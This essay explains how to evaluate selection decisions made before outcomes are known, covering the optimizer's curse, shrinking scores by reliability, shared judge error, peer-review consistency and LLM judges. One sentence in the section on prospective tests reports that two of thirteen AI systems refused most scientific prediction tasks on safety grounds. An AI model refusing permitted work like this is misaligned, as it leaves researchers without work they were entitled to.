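# Evaluating selection decisions made before outcomes are known

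## What it means to choose before outcomes are known

Many important choices involve picking a few options from a long list based on estimates, and learning only later, if ever, how good the options were. Research funders choose proposals this way, employers choose applicants, drug developers choose molecules, and engineers choose the version of a model that scores best on a test. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have studied how such choices go wrong, mostly in separate literatures and under different names. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) treats funding, hiring and model selection as one kind of system, made of fallible judges and rules for combining their judgments. Much of what goes wrong in one of these fields does have a close counterpart in the others.

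Suppose a funder has 100 research proposals and money for five. A panel of reviewers reads all 100 and gives each a mark out of 100. The funder pays for the five with the highest marks. Two years later the projects finish, and other experts use the same scale to rate what each one achieved.

The proposals are the candidates, meaning the options to choose from. The panel is the evaluator, which can be anything that assigns scores before the outcomes are known, such as a person, a committee, a set of test questions or a statistical model. A score is the evaluator's estimate, at the time of the decision, of what a candidate is worth. The selection rule is the procedure that turns scores into choices. Here the rule is "take the top five", but it could also be "take everything above 80" or "draw lots among the top twenty". The outcome is the later observation that people treat as the truth about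 a candidate, which machine-learning researchers call the ground truth.

The words "treat as" matter in that last definition. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no gold standard exists for the quality of a proposal, and that a reviewer's score is partly a guess at the chance of success. The results don't settle a proposal's quality either, because someone has to decide how to measure them. Citation counts are usually used, but Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, reject citation counts alone as a measure of scientific impact, partly because scientists tend to cite whatever helps their argument. Lindner and Nakamura have a stake in this, since their employer, the US National Institutes of Health, runs the peer review in question. An evaluator's accuracy is therefore always relative to a particular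 outcome.

### Three questions about a disappointing result

Suppose two of the five funded projects fail. One critic says that the panel can't judge research. Another says that better proposals were in the pile. A third says that the funder should never have backed those two. These complaints sound alike, but they answer different questions:

- Is the evaluator accurate on a typical candidate?
- Did the selection rule choose well among the candidates available?
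- Was this particular choice reasonable, given what the funder knew when it made it?

To measure accuracy on a typical candidate, someone draws proposals at random and finds the usual gap between score and eventual outcome. People tend to mean this kind of accuracy when they ask whether an evaluator is any good, but it is a weaker guide to the resulting choices than they might hope. A panel that adds ten points to every proposal is wrong by ten points every time, yet it picks the same five proposals as it would without the error. Arbuzov similarly observes that an error that raises every score equally on a leaderboard of AI models cannot change the winner.

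The opposite case, in which a judge's scores are accurate overall but lead to poor choices, does more harm. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes several answers to one question and an automated judge scores them, so that the user receives only the best. If four answers have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same top score, the system picks one at random. The average quality of that pick is about 0.74, although an answer worth 0.90 was available. Over a whole dataset, the judge's scores may still track quality well because they separate easy questions from hard ones. A funding panel has the same problem if it reliably tells hopeless proposals from decent ones but cannot rank the best twenty.

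When good candidates are rare, a method can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the candidates it selects. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, used a drug-discovery dataset in which only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. A standard method gave each molecule a set of possible answers, and about 90% of those sets contained the correct one. But about 80% of the molecules given the single answer "active" were inactive. Most molecules got the answer "active or inactive", which cannot be wrong, so all of the method's errors fell among the molecules that a chemist would have picked for further work.

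*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compares ways of using a limited number of human ratings on 19 competing AI systems, and finds that a plan that makes the estimate for each system more accurate can lower the chance of picking the best one. Picking correctly depends on the error in the estimated difference between two systems, which depends on whether the errors in their individual estimates are correlated.

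The quality of the choices therefore needs its own test, and when every outcome is available, the natural test is to compare each choice with the best candidate in the pool. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), which is about automatically improving the software around a language model, allows this comparison. It estimated scores for 60 candidate programs from partial tests, then ran all 60 on the full set of 130 tasks. With a fifth of the full testing budget, the program with the highest estimated score was actually the 12th best, at 51.3% against 54.7% for the best. With 7% of the budget, the estimated scores had almost no relation to the true ranking (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but the top scorer still came 10th. *Task-CoEvolve* takes this as a sign that even such weak estimates keep poor candidates out. That seems too generous, since a random pick would land in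 the top ten one time in six, and a selection rule has to be judged over many decisions.

Funders rarely see every outcome, but they can still compare selection rules while holding the number of places fixed. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested which of 10,625 papers rejected by a large machine-learning conference different rules would have rescued, and how heavily other researchers later cited those papers. With extra places equal to a tenth of the accepted papers, ranking by the reviewers' average score picked papers that placed 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a lottery's picks. A rule that favoured papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the lottery. Both rules used the same scores from the same reviewers, so the difference comes from the rule rather than the panel.

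### Why one bad result does not show a bad decision

Whether a choice was reasonable depends on the information available at the time, but people tend to let the outcome affect their judgment. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of the patients who had it. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, even though they knew the odds in both versions and had been told to judge the thinking behind the decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the effect again.

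The students were mistaken because if 100 such patients have the operation, and all 100 decisions are right, about eight patients will still die. Similarly, a funder that backs projects with a 60% chance of success should expect four in ten to fail. A single success or failure is therefore only weak evidence of whether the decision was good. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives an everyday example of the same mistake, in which a company judges its hiring decisions by how the new employee performs, regardless of how carefully it chose.

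Baron and Hershey still allow two legitimate uses of outcomes. An outsider who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad outcome as a hint that the odds were bad. Over a run of similar decisions, outcomes can also show that the estimated odds were wrong. If 25 of the 100 patients died, the figure of 8% was probably wrong, and the next patient should be given a different one. For the funder, this means keeping a record of scores and reasons from the day of the decision, because without it nobody can later tell a bad decision from a good one that turned out badly.

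### Evaluation and optimisation

Now suppose the panel's scores are unbiased, meaning that if the panel could score the same proposal afresh many times, the scores would average out to the proposal's true value. Any single score could still be too high or too low.

The funder can use this panel for evaluation or optimisation. Evaluation means estimating the value of a candidate fixed in advance, as when the funder settles on proposal 37 before seeing any marks and then looks at its mark to estimate its worth. That mark is as likely to be too high as too low. Optimisation means picking a candidate because its estimate is high, as when the funder reads all 100 marks and takes the highest. The winner's mark is then too high on average, even though the panel is the same.

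Every score mixes true value with luck, and both help a proposal reach the top of the list. If all the proposals were equally good, the one with the luckiest score would win. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. They called this the optimizer's curse, though it also has an older name from auctions, the winner's curse. The size of the effect depends on how many candidates compete and how noisy their scores are.

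A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's result, describes nine boxes that each hold 45 gold coins. Each box is labeled with the number of coins plus a random error, as likely to be positive as negative, and the labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks a box before reading any labels gets a fair estimate from its label, but someone who picks the box labeled 60 because of its label gets only 45 coins. A tenth box, accurately labeled 50, would have been a better choice, so the error can lose the chooser coins as well as cause disappointment.

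If marks are unbiased, the proposals truly worth 70 will receive marks that average 70. The funder, however, knows the marks and needs to estimate the values. If 90 is near the top of the list, the proposals that received a 90 are usually worth less than 90 on average, even when the marks are unbiased.

A second score can correct the error that comes from using one score both to select a candidate and to evaluate it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies an automated judge whose scoring is partly random. Reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate its value, while a single fresh score, independent of the earlier ones, gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average rating of the winner. The fresh score is used for evaluation rather than optimisation, because the winner was fixed before the score existed. The funder could do the same by having the panel mark its five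 winners again, independently of their first marks.

A fresh mark removes only the luck, though. Arbuzov divides a judge's error into noise, which changes from one judgment to the next, and bias, which stays with the judge. If the panel is biased toward fashionable topics, fashionable proposals will win, and the same panel will overrate them again the second time. Detecting this bias requires outcomes or judges who don't share it.

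In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a team tried several versions of an AI system and reported the best score on the same test questions it had used to pick the winner. The reported score overstated the system's performance by 1.5 percentage points when the team tried 3 versions and by 4 points when it tried 50. If two teams report results this way, comparing their scores is partly comparing how many versions each team tried.

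### Which outcomes come back

How much anyone can later learn about an evaluator or a selection rule depends on which outcomes are observed and whether the choice affected them.

| Situation | Example | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome eventually arrives | Engineers score 60 programs on partial tests, then run all 60 on the full test | Believing the winner's first score; taking one lucky pick for skill |
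| Only the chosen reveal outcomes | A lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants | Never noticing good candidates among the rejected; judging the evaluator on an unrepresentative group |
| Outcomes arrive late and unevenly | Papers gather citations over years, and some records are hard to find | Counting "not yet" as failure; letting the quickest results stand for all |
| The choice changes the outcome or the later pool | A funder revises a project before paying for it; new employees join the next hiring panel | Crediting the evaluator with what the choice caused; letting a preference feed itself |

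In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the lender's problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Where a model was stricter than the human loan officers, the company could use repayment records to check whether the model was right. Where the model was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment record to check. Such data are called selective labels. The lender can see the mistakes that lost it money, but the mistakes it can't see mostly harm applicants who would have repaid.

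Outcome data can become available at different times, as it did for the rejected papers in Wang's study. Wang found citation records for 69.8% of them overall, but for 85.9% of those from 2022 or earlier. Counting every paper without a record as uncited would therefore penalise the recent years.

A choice can also change the pool for later choices. Arbuzov models a team of twelve people who hire their own replacements and slightly prefer people of their own type. A seven-to-five majority that arose by chance can last a long time because new hires help choose later ones. A larger pool of applicants makes this worse because a weaker preference is then enough to sustain the majority.

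Real funders often face several of these situations at once. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications for the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health in 2007 and 2008. The agency funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded applications had scores in the best 30 percent, so there are almost no outcomes for applications with worse scores. Officials chose the few exceptions for their promise, so these were not a random sample. Officials also negotiated smaller budgets and shorter projects before paying, and cut more where the scores were worse. Some outcomes therefore come from projects that differ from the ones the reviewers scored.

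Even a very large study is limited if it includes only funded proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants with scores in the best 20 percent and found that the scores did a poor job of separating the more productive grants from the less productive. This is good evidence against fine distinctions near the top, where a funder with little money has to draw its line. But it doesn't show whether reviewers can distinguish the best fifth of proposals from the rest. Lindner and Nakamura argue that testing this would require funding projects drawn at random from the whole range of scores, which no one had done at the NIH when they wrote.

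## Correcting the score of the chosen candidate

Smith and Winkler illustrate the optimizer's curse with three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. A decision-maker who takes the highest estimate at face value will therefore overestimate that option's value by 0.85 on average.

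Even when the options aren't equally good, the winning score is on average at least as high as the winner's true value. The winning score is never lower than the truly best option's score, which is right on average, and the winner can't be worth more than the best option. Whenever luck can change which option wins, the winning score is too high on average. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove this for machine-learning models that share one set of test questions. They also show that real differences between the models can only reduce the bias. If the models are equally good and the errors are normal, a test with four times as many questions halves the bias.

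Differences between the options' true values reduce the overestimate of the chosen option less than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated the overestimate for three options as their true values move apart. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. At a gap of two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21.

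### The funder's 100 proposals

Now take the funder with 100 proposals. To keep the arithmetic simple, count the average proposal as worth zero, and suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The panel adds independent noise, also normal with a standard deviation of 1:

score = true value + noise

The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between candidates, where variance is the square of the standard deviation:

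reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of noise)

Here the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

The top score depends on the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates this value: 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. There is no simple exact formula, but *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a good approximation, the point with a share (N − 0.375) ÷ (N + 0.25) of the distribution below it. For any other normal distribution, the expected maximum is this value times the standard deviation, plus the average.

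The funder should therefore expect a top score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The best proposal in the pile is worth 2.51 on average. To find what the top-scoring proposal is worth, the funder has to shrink its score toward the average:

expected true value = average + reliability × (score − average)

With a reliability of 0.5, this gives 1.77. At that reliability, value and noise have the same spread, so a score of 3.55 is as likely to come from a value of 2 and noise of 1.55 as from a value of 1.55 and noise of 2. On average, half of the score is noise. On a scale where the average mark is 50 and true values have a standard deviation of 10, the winner gets about 85 and is worth about 68, while the best proposal is worth about 75.

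The funder expects 3.55 and gets 1.77, when 2.51 was available. A simple calculation can correct the expectation in advance, but no arithmetic on the same scores can recover the lost 0.74.

The second loss depends on the square root of the reliability. The winner's expected value is the reliability times the standard deviation of the scores times the expected maximum. The first two factors multiply to the square root of the reliability times the standard deviation of the true values. The best candidate's expected value is the standard deviation of the true values times the same expected maximum. The ratio of the two expected values is therefore the square root of the reliability, so the funder captures √0.5, or 71%, of the gain that a perfect evaluator would achieve over a random pick. The table uses the same 100 proposals and true values throughout and changes only the noise.

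| Reliability | Expected top score | Winner's expected true value | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 89% |
| 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 100% |

Poor evaluators can still be useful. Even when noise makes up three-quarters of the variance in their scores, choosing the top scorer delivers half the possible gain. But noise also raises the winning score, so a high top score can be a sign of a bad panel.

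The square-root rule also holds when the funder takes the top five. The five truly best proposals are worth about 2.0 each on average, and the panel's five about 1.4. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) shows that, under the same normal model, the reliability and the share of candidates selected determine how many of the best candidates get in. With a reliability of 0.5 and 5% selected, about 40% of them do, or two of the five. A funder can therefore miss three of the five best proposals and still get 71% of the gain, because the proposals chosen in their place are mostly good.

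The model is also useful for planning. Suppose the panel has time for 100 readings and the funder wants one winner. If the panel reads all 100 proposals once, the winner is worth 1.77. If the funder discards 50 proposals at random and the panel reads the rest twice, with independent noise in each reading, the reliability of the average mark rises to 0.67 and the winner is worth 1.84. If the panel instead reads only 25 proposals, four times each, the winner is worth 1.76. With five places to fill, reading every proposal once is slightly better than reading half of them twice (1.43 against 1.39 per winner).

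These figures hold only if the noise in scores is random. The errors can grow much larger if applicants learn to exploit the panel's weaknesses or if each round's winners influence the next round's candidates.

### When the correction changes the choice

If every candidate has the same reliability and the same average, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same proportion. The order stays the same, so the funder picks the same proposals but expects less from them. The lower expectation still matters when the funder compares the winner with something outside the list. If a project has to be worth 2.0 to justify its cost, a winner that scored 3.55 but has an expected value of 1.77 isn't worth funding.

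Correcting the scores can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose proposal A scores 2 in a field the panel knows well, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Proposal B scores 3 in an unfamiliar field, where the standard deviation is 1.5. The reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.31, so A is worth 1.6 on average and B only 0.9, and the funder should prefer A despite its lower score.

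Without the correction, candidates with noisy scores are overrepresented at the top of the list. Arbuzov simulates auctions in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them and differ only in how noisy their estimates of its value are. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the auctions and the noisiest wins 20.5%. A bidder with a perfect estimate would win only when all nine others guessed too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Arbuzov also cites a finding from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Test averages are noisier in small schools because they have fewer pupils.

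If the funder can't tell which scores are noisy, a proposal with a higher score can be worth less on average. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the proposals and 3 for the other half, and the funder doesn't know which are which. A proposal that scores 2 is worth 0.78 on average, but one that scores 4 is worth only 0.43. A precise panel almost never gives a 4, so a 4 is mostly evidence that the score is noisy.

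The order can also change when candidates come from groups with different averages. If past projects were worth 1 on average in one field and 0 in another, two proposals that both score 2 have expected values of 1.5 and 1.0 at a reliability of 0.5. The applicant from the field with the lower average would need a score of 3 to match the other. This is the best forecast if the averages are right, but it marks people down for the record of others in their field. Differences in noise raise a similar problem. Arbuzov notes that a high cutoff on raw scores lets in too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, while an evaluator who corrects for noise lets in too few of them. An excellent applicant whom the panel finds hard to judge can have almost no chance of a high corrected score. The correction gives the funder the best expected value today, but the funder may have good reasons to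 accept a bit less, such as fairness or the wish to learn about a new field.

### Fixed quotas and fixed cut-offs

Noise affects a funder with five places to fill differently from one that funds everything above a set mark. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) proves that when the number of places is fixed, reducing the noise never lowers the average true value of the chosen candidates. This holds for distributions of any shape, even if the errors depend on the true values.

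With a fixed cut-off, noise also changes how many candidates pass. Suppose the funder wants every proposal worth at least 1.64, which is the top 5%. A perfect panel would pass about five of the 100, worth 2.06 on average. The panel with a reliability of 0.5 passes about twelve, worth 1.17 on average, because noise lifts more ordinary proposals over the cut-off than it pushes good ones below it. If the funder shrinks each score before comparing it with 1.64, the ranking stays the same, but a proposal now needs a raw score of 3.29, which only about one in 100 gets.

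When the cut-off is lenient, more noise can raise the average value of the chosen group. Suppose that without noise 90% of proposals would pass, with an average value of 0.20. With the panel's noise, 82% pass and their average is 0.23. The average rises because the noise removes many proposals that were only just good enough. But the funder is worse off, since it has lost projects that met its standard and taken on some that didn't. Lu and Smits measure this damage by adding up how far each wrongly accepted or rejected candidate lies from the cut-off, and they show that the total never falls as noise increases. If errors are normal and independent of true value, a little noise can raise the average only when more than about 80% of candidates would pass without it. So the average quality of the people hired or projects funded is a poor way to compare two evaluators who use a fixed standard.

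A fixed cut-off can also work badly when the pool changes. In a simulation with 100 candidates for ten places, Arbuzov lets the average quality of the pool drift without the evaluator's knowledge. Choosing the top ten achieves 96% of the best possible total however far the pool drifts. A cut-off set in advance achieves between 64% and 85%, mostly because places go unfilled. The simulation counts an empty place as zero, which is a harsh way to judge a cut-off, since a funder with a weak pool may be right to keep its money.

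### Where the prior comes from

The correction depends on a prior, which describes how true values are spread before anyone looks at the scores, here using an average and a standard deviation. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee against disappointment fails if the assumed prior differs from the real one. The resulting error can be large. If the reliability is really 0.5 but the funder believes it is 0.8, it will value its winner at 2.84 rather than 1.77. If it believes the reliability is 0.2, it will value the winner at 0.71 and may turn down a good project.

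I don't think this objection is a reason to leave the scores alone.

Taking a score at face value also relies on a prior, either that the noise is zero or that true values could lie anywhere, and for most panels that is wrong. The funder can estimate the prior's average and spread from the whole set of scores instead of assuming them, as Smith and Winkler do with a hierarchical model. The average of the 100 marks estimates the average true value. If the marks have a variance of 2, and repeated marking shows that the noise has a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1.

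If the prior is right, picking the candidate with the highest corrected value does not bring the curse back. Another reader of the same essay worried that it would, because the corrected values are themselves estimates. But each corrected value is the average true value of candidates with that score, and the funder chooses using only the scores, so knowing that a candidate won gives no reason to correct its value further.

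The objection is stronger in two other situations. One is when the true values don't follow a bell curve. Suppose 99 proposals in 100 are ordinary and one is a breakthrough worth 10. A proposal that scores 10 is then almost certainly the breakthrough, but the standard formula would lower its estimated value to about 6.7. The pool provides little evidence about the shape of the distribution at the very top, where the funder is choosing.

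The other is a one-off choice with nothing comparable to learn from. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a charity evaluator who sees a calculation that some speculative project has astronomical value. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 and its error has a standard deviation of 100. If such projects usually differ in value by about 1, the corrected value is 0.1. If they usually differ by about 10, it is 9.9. Nobody knows the typical difference, yet a tenfold change in it changes the corrected value about a hundredfold. Bayesian arithmetic can show the evaluator that the decision depends on the typical difference, but not how large that difference is.

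If the funder makes such decisions repeatedly, it can check its prior by asking an independent panel to mark the winners again and comparing the new marks with the corrected scores. If the new marks are much lower on average, the funder has shrunk the original scores too little.

### Scoring candidates twice

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to have two independent panels score the same candidates. If the panels' scores have only the true values in common, their correlation equals the reliability. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has done this twice on a large scale.

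In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (25.9%). Both committees accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The correlation between their average scores was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

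Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The correlation between the committees' scores was 0.575 at first and 0.586 after the submitters had replied and the reviewers had talked, so the replies and discussion made the committees hardly any more consistent with each other.

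The square-root rule suggests that acceptance in 2014 was less random than the coin toss many people took the result to imply. With a reliability of 0.55, a committee captures about 74% of the possible gain in whatever quality the two committees both judge. Half the accepted list can change between committees because many papers near the cutoff are about equally good.

Two committees agree less as a conference becomes more selective. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted only the papers selected for talks or special attention, one committee had chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. Arbuzov shows that this follows from the model. If two sets of normal scores have a correlation of 0.55, the second committee would reject 32% of the first one's choices when both accept half the papers, and 64% when both accept a tenth. The same calculation gives 48% for the 2014 conference and 49%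 for 2021, close to what happened. This is a weak test of the model because the calculation uses the measured correlation.

Reliability should be measured on the whole pool, or on a random sample of it as NeurIPS did, rather than on the selected candidates. Selected candidates differ less in true quality, so reviewers have less real variation to detect. Arbuzov calculates that a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' scores falls to 0.27 among the top 10% chosen by a third, equally reliable reviewer. In a mock review of 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which had won funding either at once or after revision, the estimated agreement between reviewers was zero. That result is weak evidence about whether the same reviewers could tell those applications from rejected ones.

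If reviewers' errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k reviews follows from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The NeurIPS results don't fit this formula well. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of a reviewer's score into 1.28 for quality that reviewers agree on, 0.24 for how generous the reviewer is, and 1.27 for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After removing generosity, about half of the variance is shared, so r is 0.50 for a single reviewer. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and the formula gives 0.75 for an average of three, but Cortes and Lawrence treat the 0.50 as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. Their simulation with three reviewers also predicted too much agreement. It predicted that a second committee would accept 63% of the first one's choices, when the real figure was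 about 50%. Cortes and Lawrence say that the gap could be chance, given the small sample. The much larger 2021 experiment found about 49%, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

A more likely explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other. They read one another's reviews and discuss the paper, so they can come to share a mistake. One committee's reviews look the same whether its members share a mistake or all recognize the paper's quality, so detecting the mistake requires a second committee.

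### Errors that judges share

A second committee can't expose a mistake that both committees make. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Their own data offer weak evidence of this problem. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations seven years later was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, although scores did predict citations among the rejected papers. The correlation may be low partly because the accepted papers were more alike, and citations are a flawed measure of quality anyway.

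Shared error can make a worse panel look better. The original panel's noise is independent and has a variance of 1, so two such panels have a correlation of 0.5, and the winner among 100 proposals is worth 1.77. If a different kind of panel has independent noise with a variance of only 0.5, but also a taste for fashionable topics that adds a variance of 1 and is the same in every panel of its kind, two of these panels have a correlation of 0.8 because the shared taste counts as agreement. Their winner is worth only 1.59. A funder that takes 0.8 as the reliability and shrinks the top score by that factor will estimate the winner's value at 3.17, twice its true value. The square root of the correlation between panels is therefore an upper limit on the fraction of the gain from perfect selection that a funder can capture, and shared error brings the real fraction below it.

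Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose each judge's error has variance V, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Arbuzov gives the standard formula for the variance of the average error of k judges:

variance of the average error = V × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance can never fall below V × ρ. A group of k judges reduces error only as much as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent judges would. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges reduce error as much as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent ones would. For the funder, ten independent reviewers, each as noisy as the original panel, would raise the winner's value from 1.77 to 2.39. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 2.01, and a thousand of them only to about 2.05.

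The same floor limits how far extra judges can reduce the winner's curse. Arbuzov considers a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models, scored by a jury of other models. Each judge's scores include random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and biases for or against particular models with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by 2.09 on average. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce this error to 0.66, but ten whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 0.89. Judges from a different model family would lower the floor, as long as their own biases aren't much larger.

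Measuring the bias that judges share requires comparing their scores with the truth. Arbuzov suggests having judges score cases with known answers several times each. Differences between one judge's repeated scores on the same case show the noise, and the gap between the judge's average and the known answer shows the bias. Comparing these gaps across judges shows how much of the bias they share.

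## Testing an evaluator by running every candidate

Testing an evaluator requires running the candidates, including the ones it rated badly, and comparing its ratings with the results. This takes years for research grants, but a small machine-learning experiment can take minutes. Several research groups have collected predictions about research ideas and compared them with the results of carrying out the ideas.

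In a prospective test, the scores exist before the outcomes do. It has four steps:

1. Record every candidate's score, the full ranking and any forecasts, and decide how to measure the outcome.
2. Run all the candidates, or a random sample drawn from the whole ranking.
3. Have judges who don't know the scores assess the results.
4. Compare the evaluator's forecasts and choices with those of simple rules, such as picking at random.

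The first step stops anyone from adjusting a forecast to fit the result. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, enforces this step by hiding each outcome until an AI system has committed to a prediction. It also shows why evaluators need to be tested on the same candidates. Two of the thirteen systems refused most of the tasks on safety grounds, so only 28 tasks have scores from all thirteen, while 94 have scores from all of the other eleven.

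The second step costs the most, but without it the funder learns nothing about how its low-scoring proposals would have turned out. Running a random sample costs less than running all 100, but it gives a less precise estimate of how well scores predict outcomes. If the true correlation between scores and outcomes is 0.5, an estimate from 20 randomly drawn projects will typically be off by about 0.17, and an estimate from 80 by about 0.08. Twenty projects are enough to distinguish a good panel from a useless one, but too few to show which of two decent panels is better.

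### What to report

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A funder needs calibrated estimates to decide whether a project is worth its cost, but calibration alone doesn't help it choose between projects. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is much more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten.

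The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.0099 and the second 0.0085. Because the event is rare, both scores look excellent next to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A Brier score therefore means little until you compare it with the score of a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen.

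Rank agreement is the correlation between the order of the scores and the order of the outcomes. It covers the whole list, but a funder mostly cares about the top. A more direct measure is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the panel's picks achieved. Calculated from observed outcomes, this share tends to be too low, because the projects with the best outcomes were partly lucky, and no panel could have predicted the luck.

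### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well expert reviewers judge ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a human expert or an AI system had written them. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from a topic they had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from AI, and each wrote a short paper about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

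| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score fell by 0.05 points for the human ideas and by 1.88 for the AI ideas, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The AI ideas went from leading by 1.17 points to trailing by 0.66, but that final gap could easily be due to chance. When each idea's reviews are averaged into one score, the gap has a p-value of 0.27, and the groups don't differ significantly on the other three measures either. Si and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.01, which they get by treating all 181 reviews as independent. Reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general,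 so the per-idea analysis is the better guide.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the larger fall. High review scores are partly luck, so AI ideas picked for them would have scored lower the second time. The team assigned the ideas at random, so lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out, though not exactly in a sample of 24. Each idea had about two reviews in the first study. If individual scores vary by about two points, as they did in the second, the average luck of 24 random ideas would typically be about 0.3 points in either direction, which is far too small to explain a fall of 1.88. The human ideas went through the same two rounds of review and barely moved on effectiveness, so a harsher scale in the second round can't explain the fall either.

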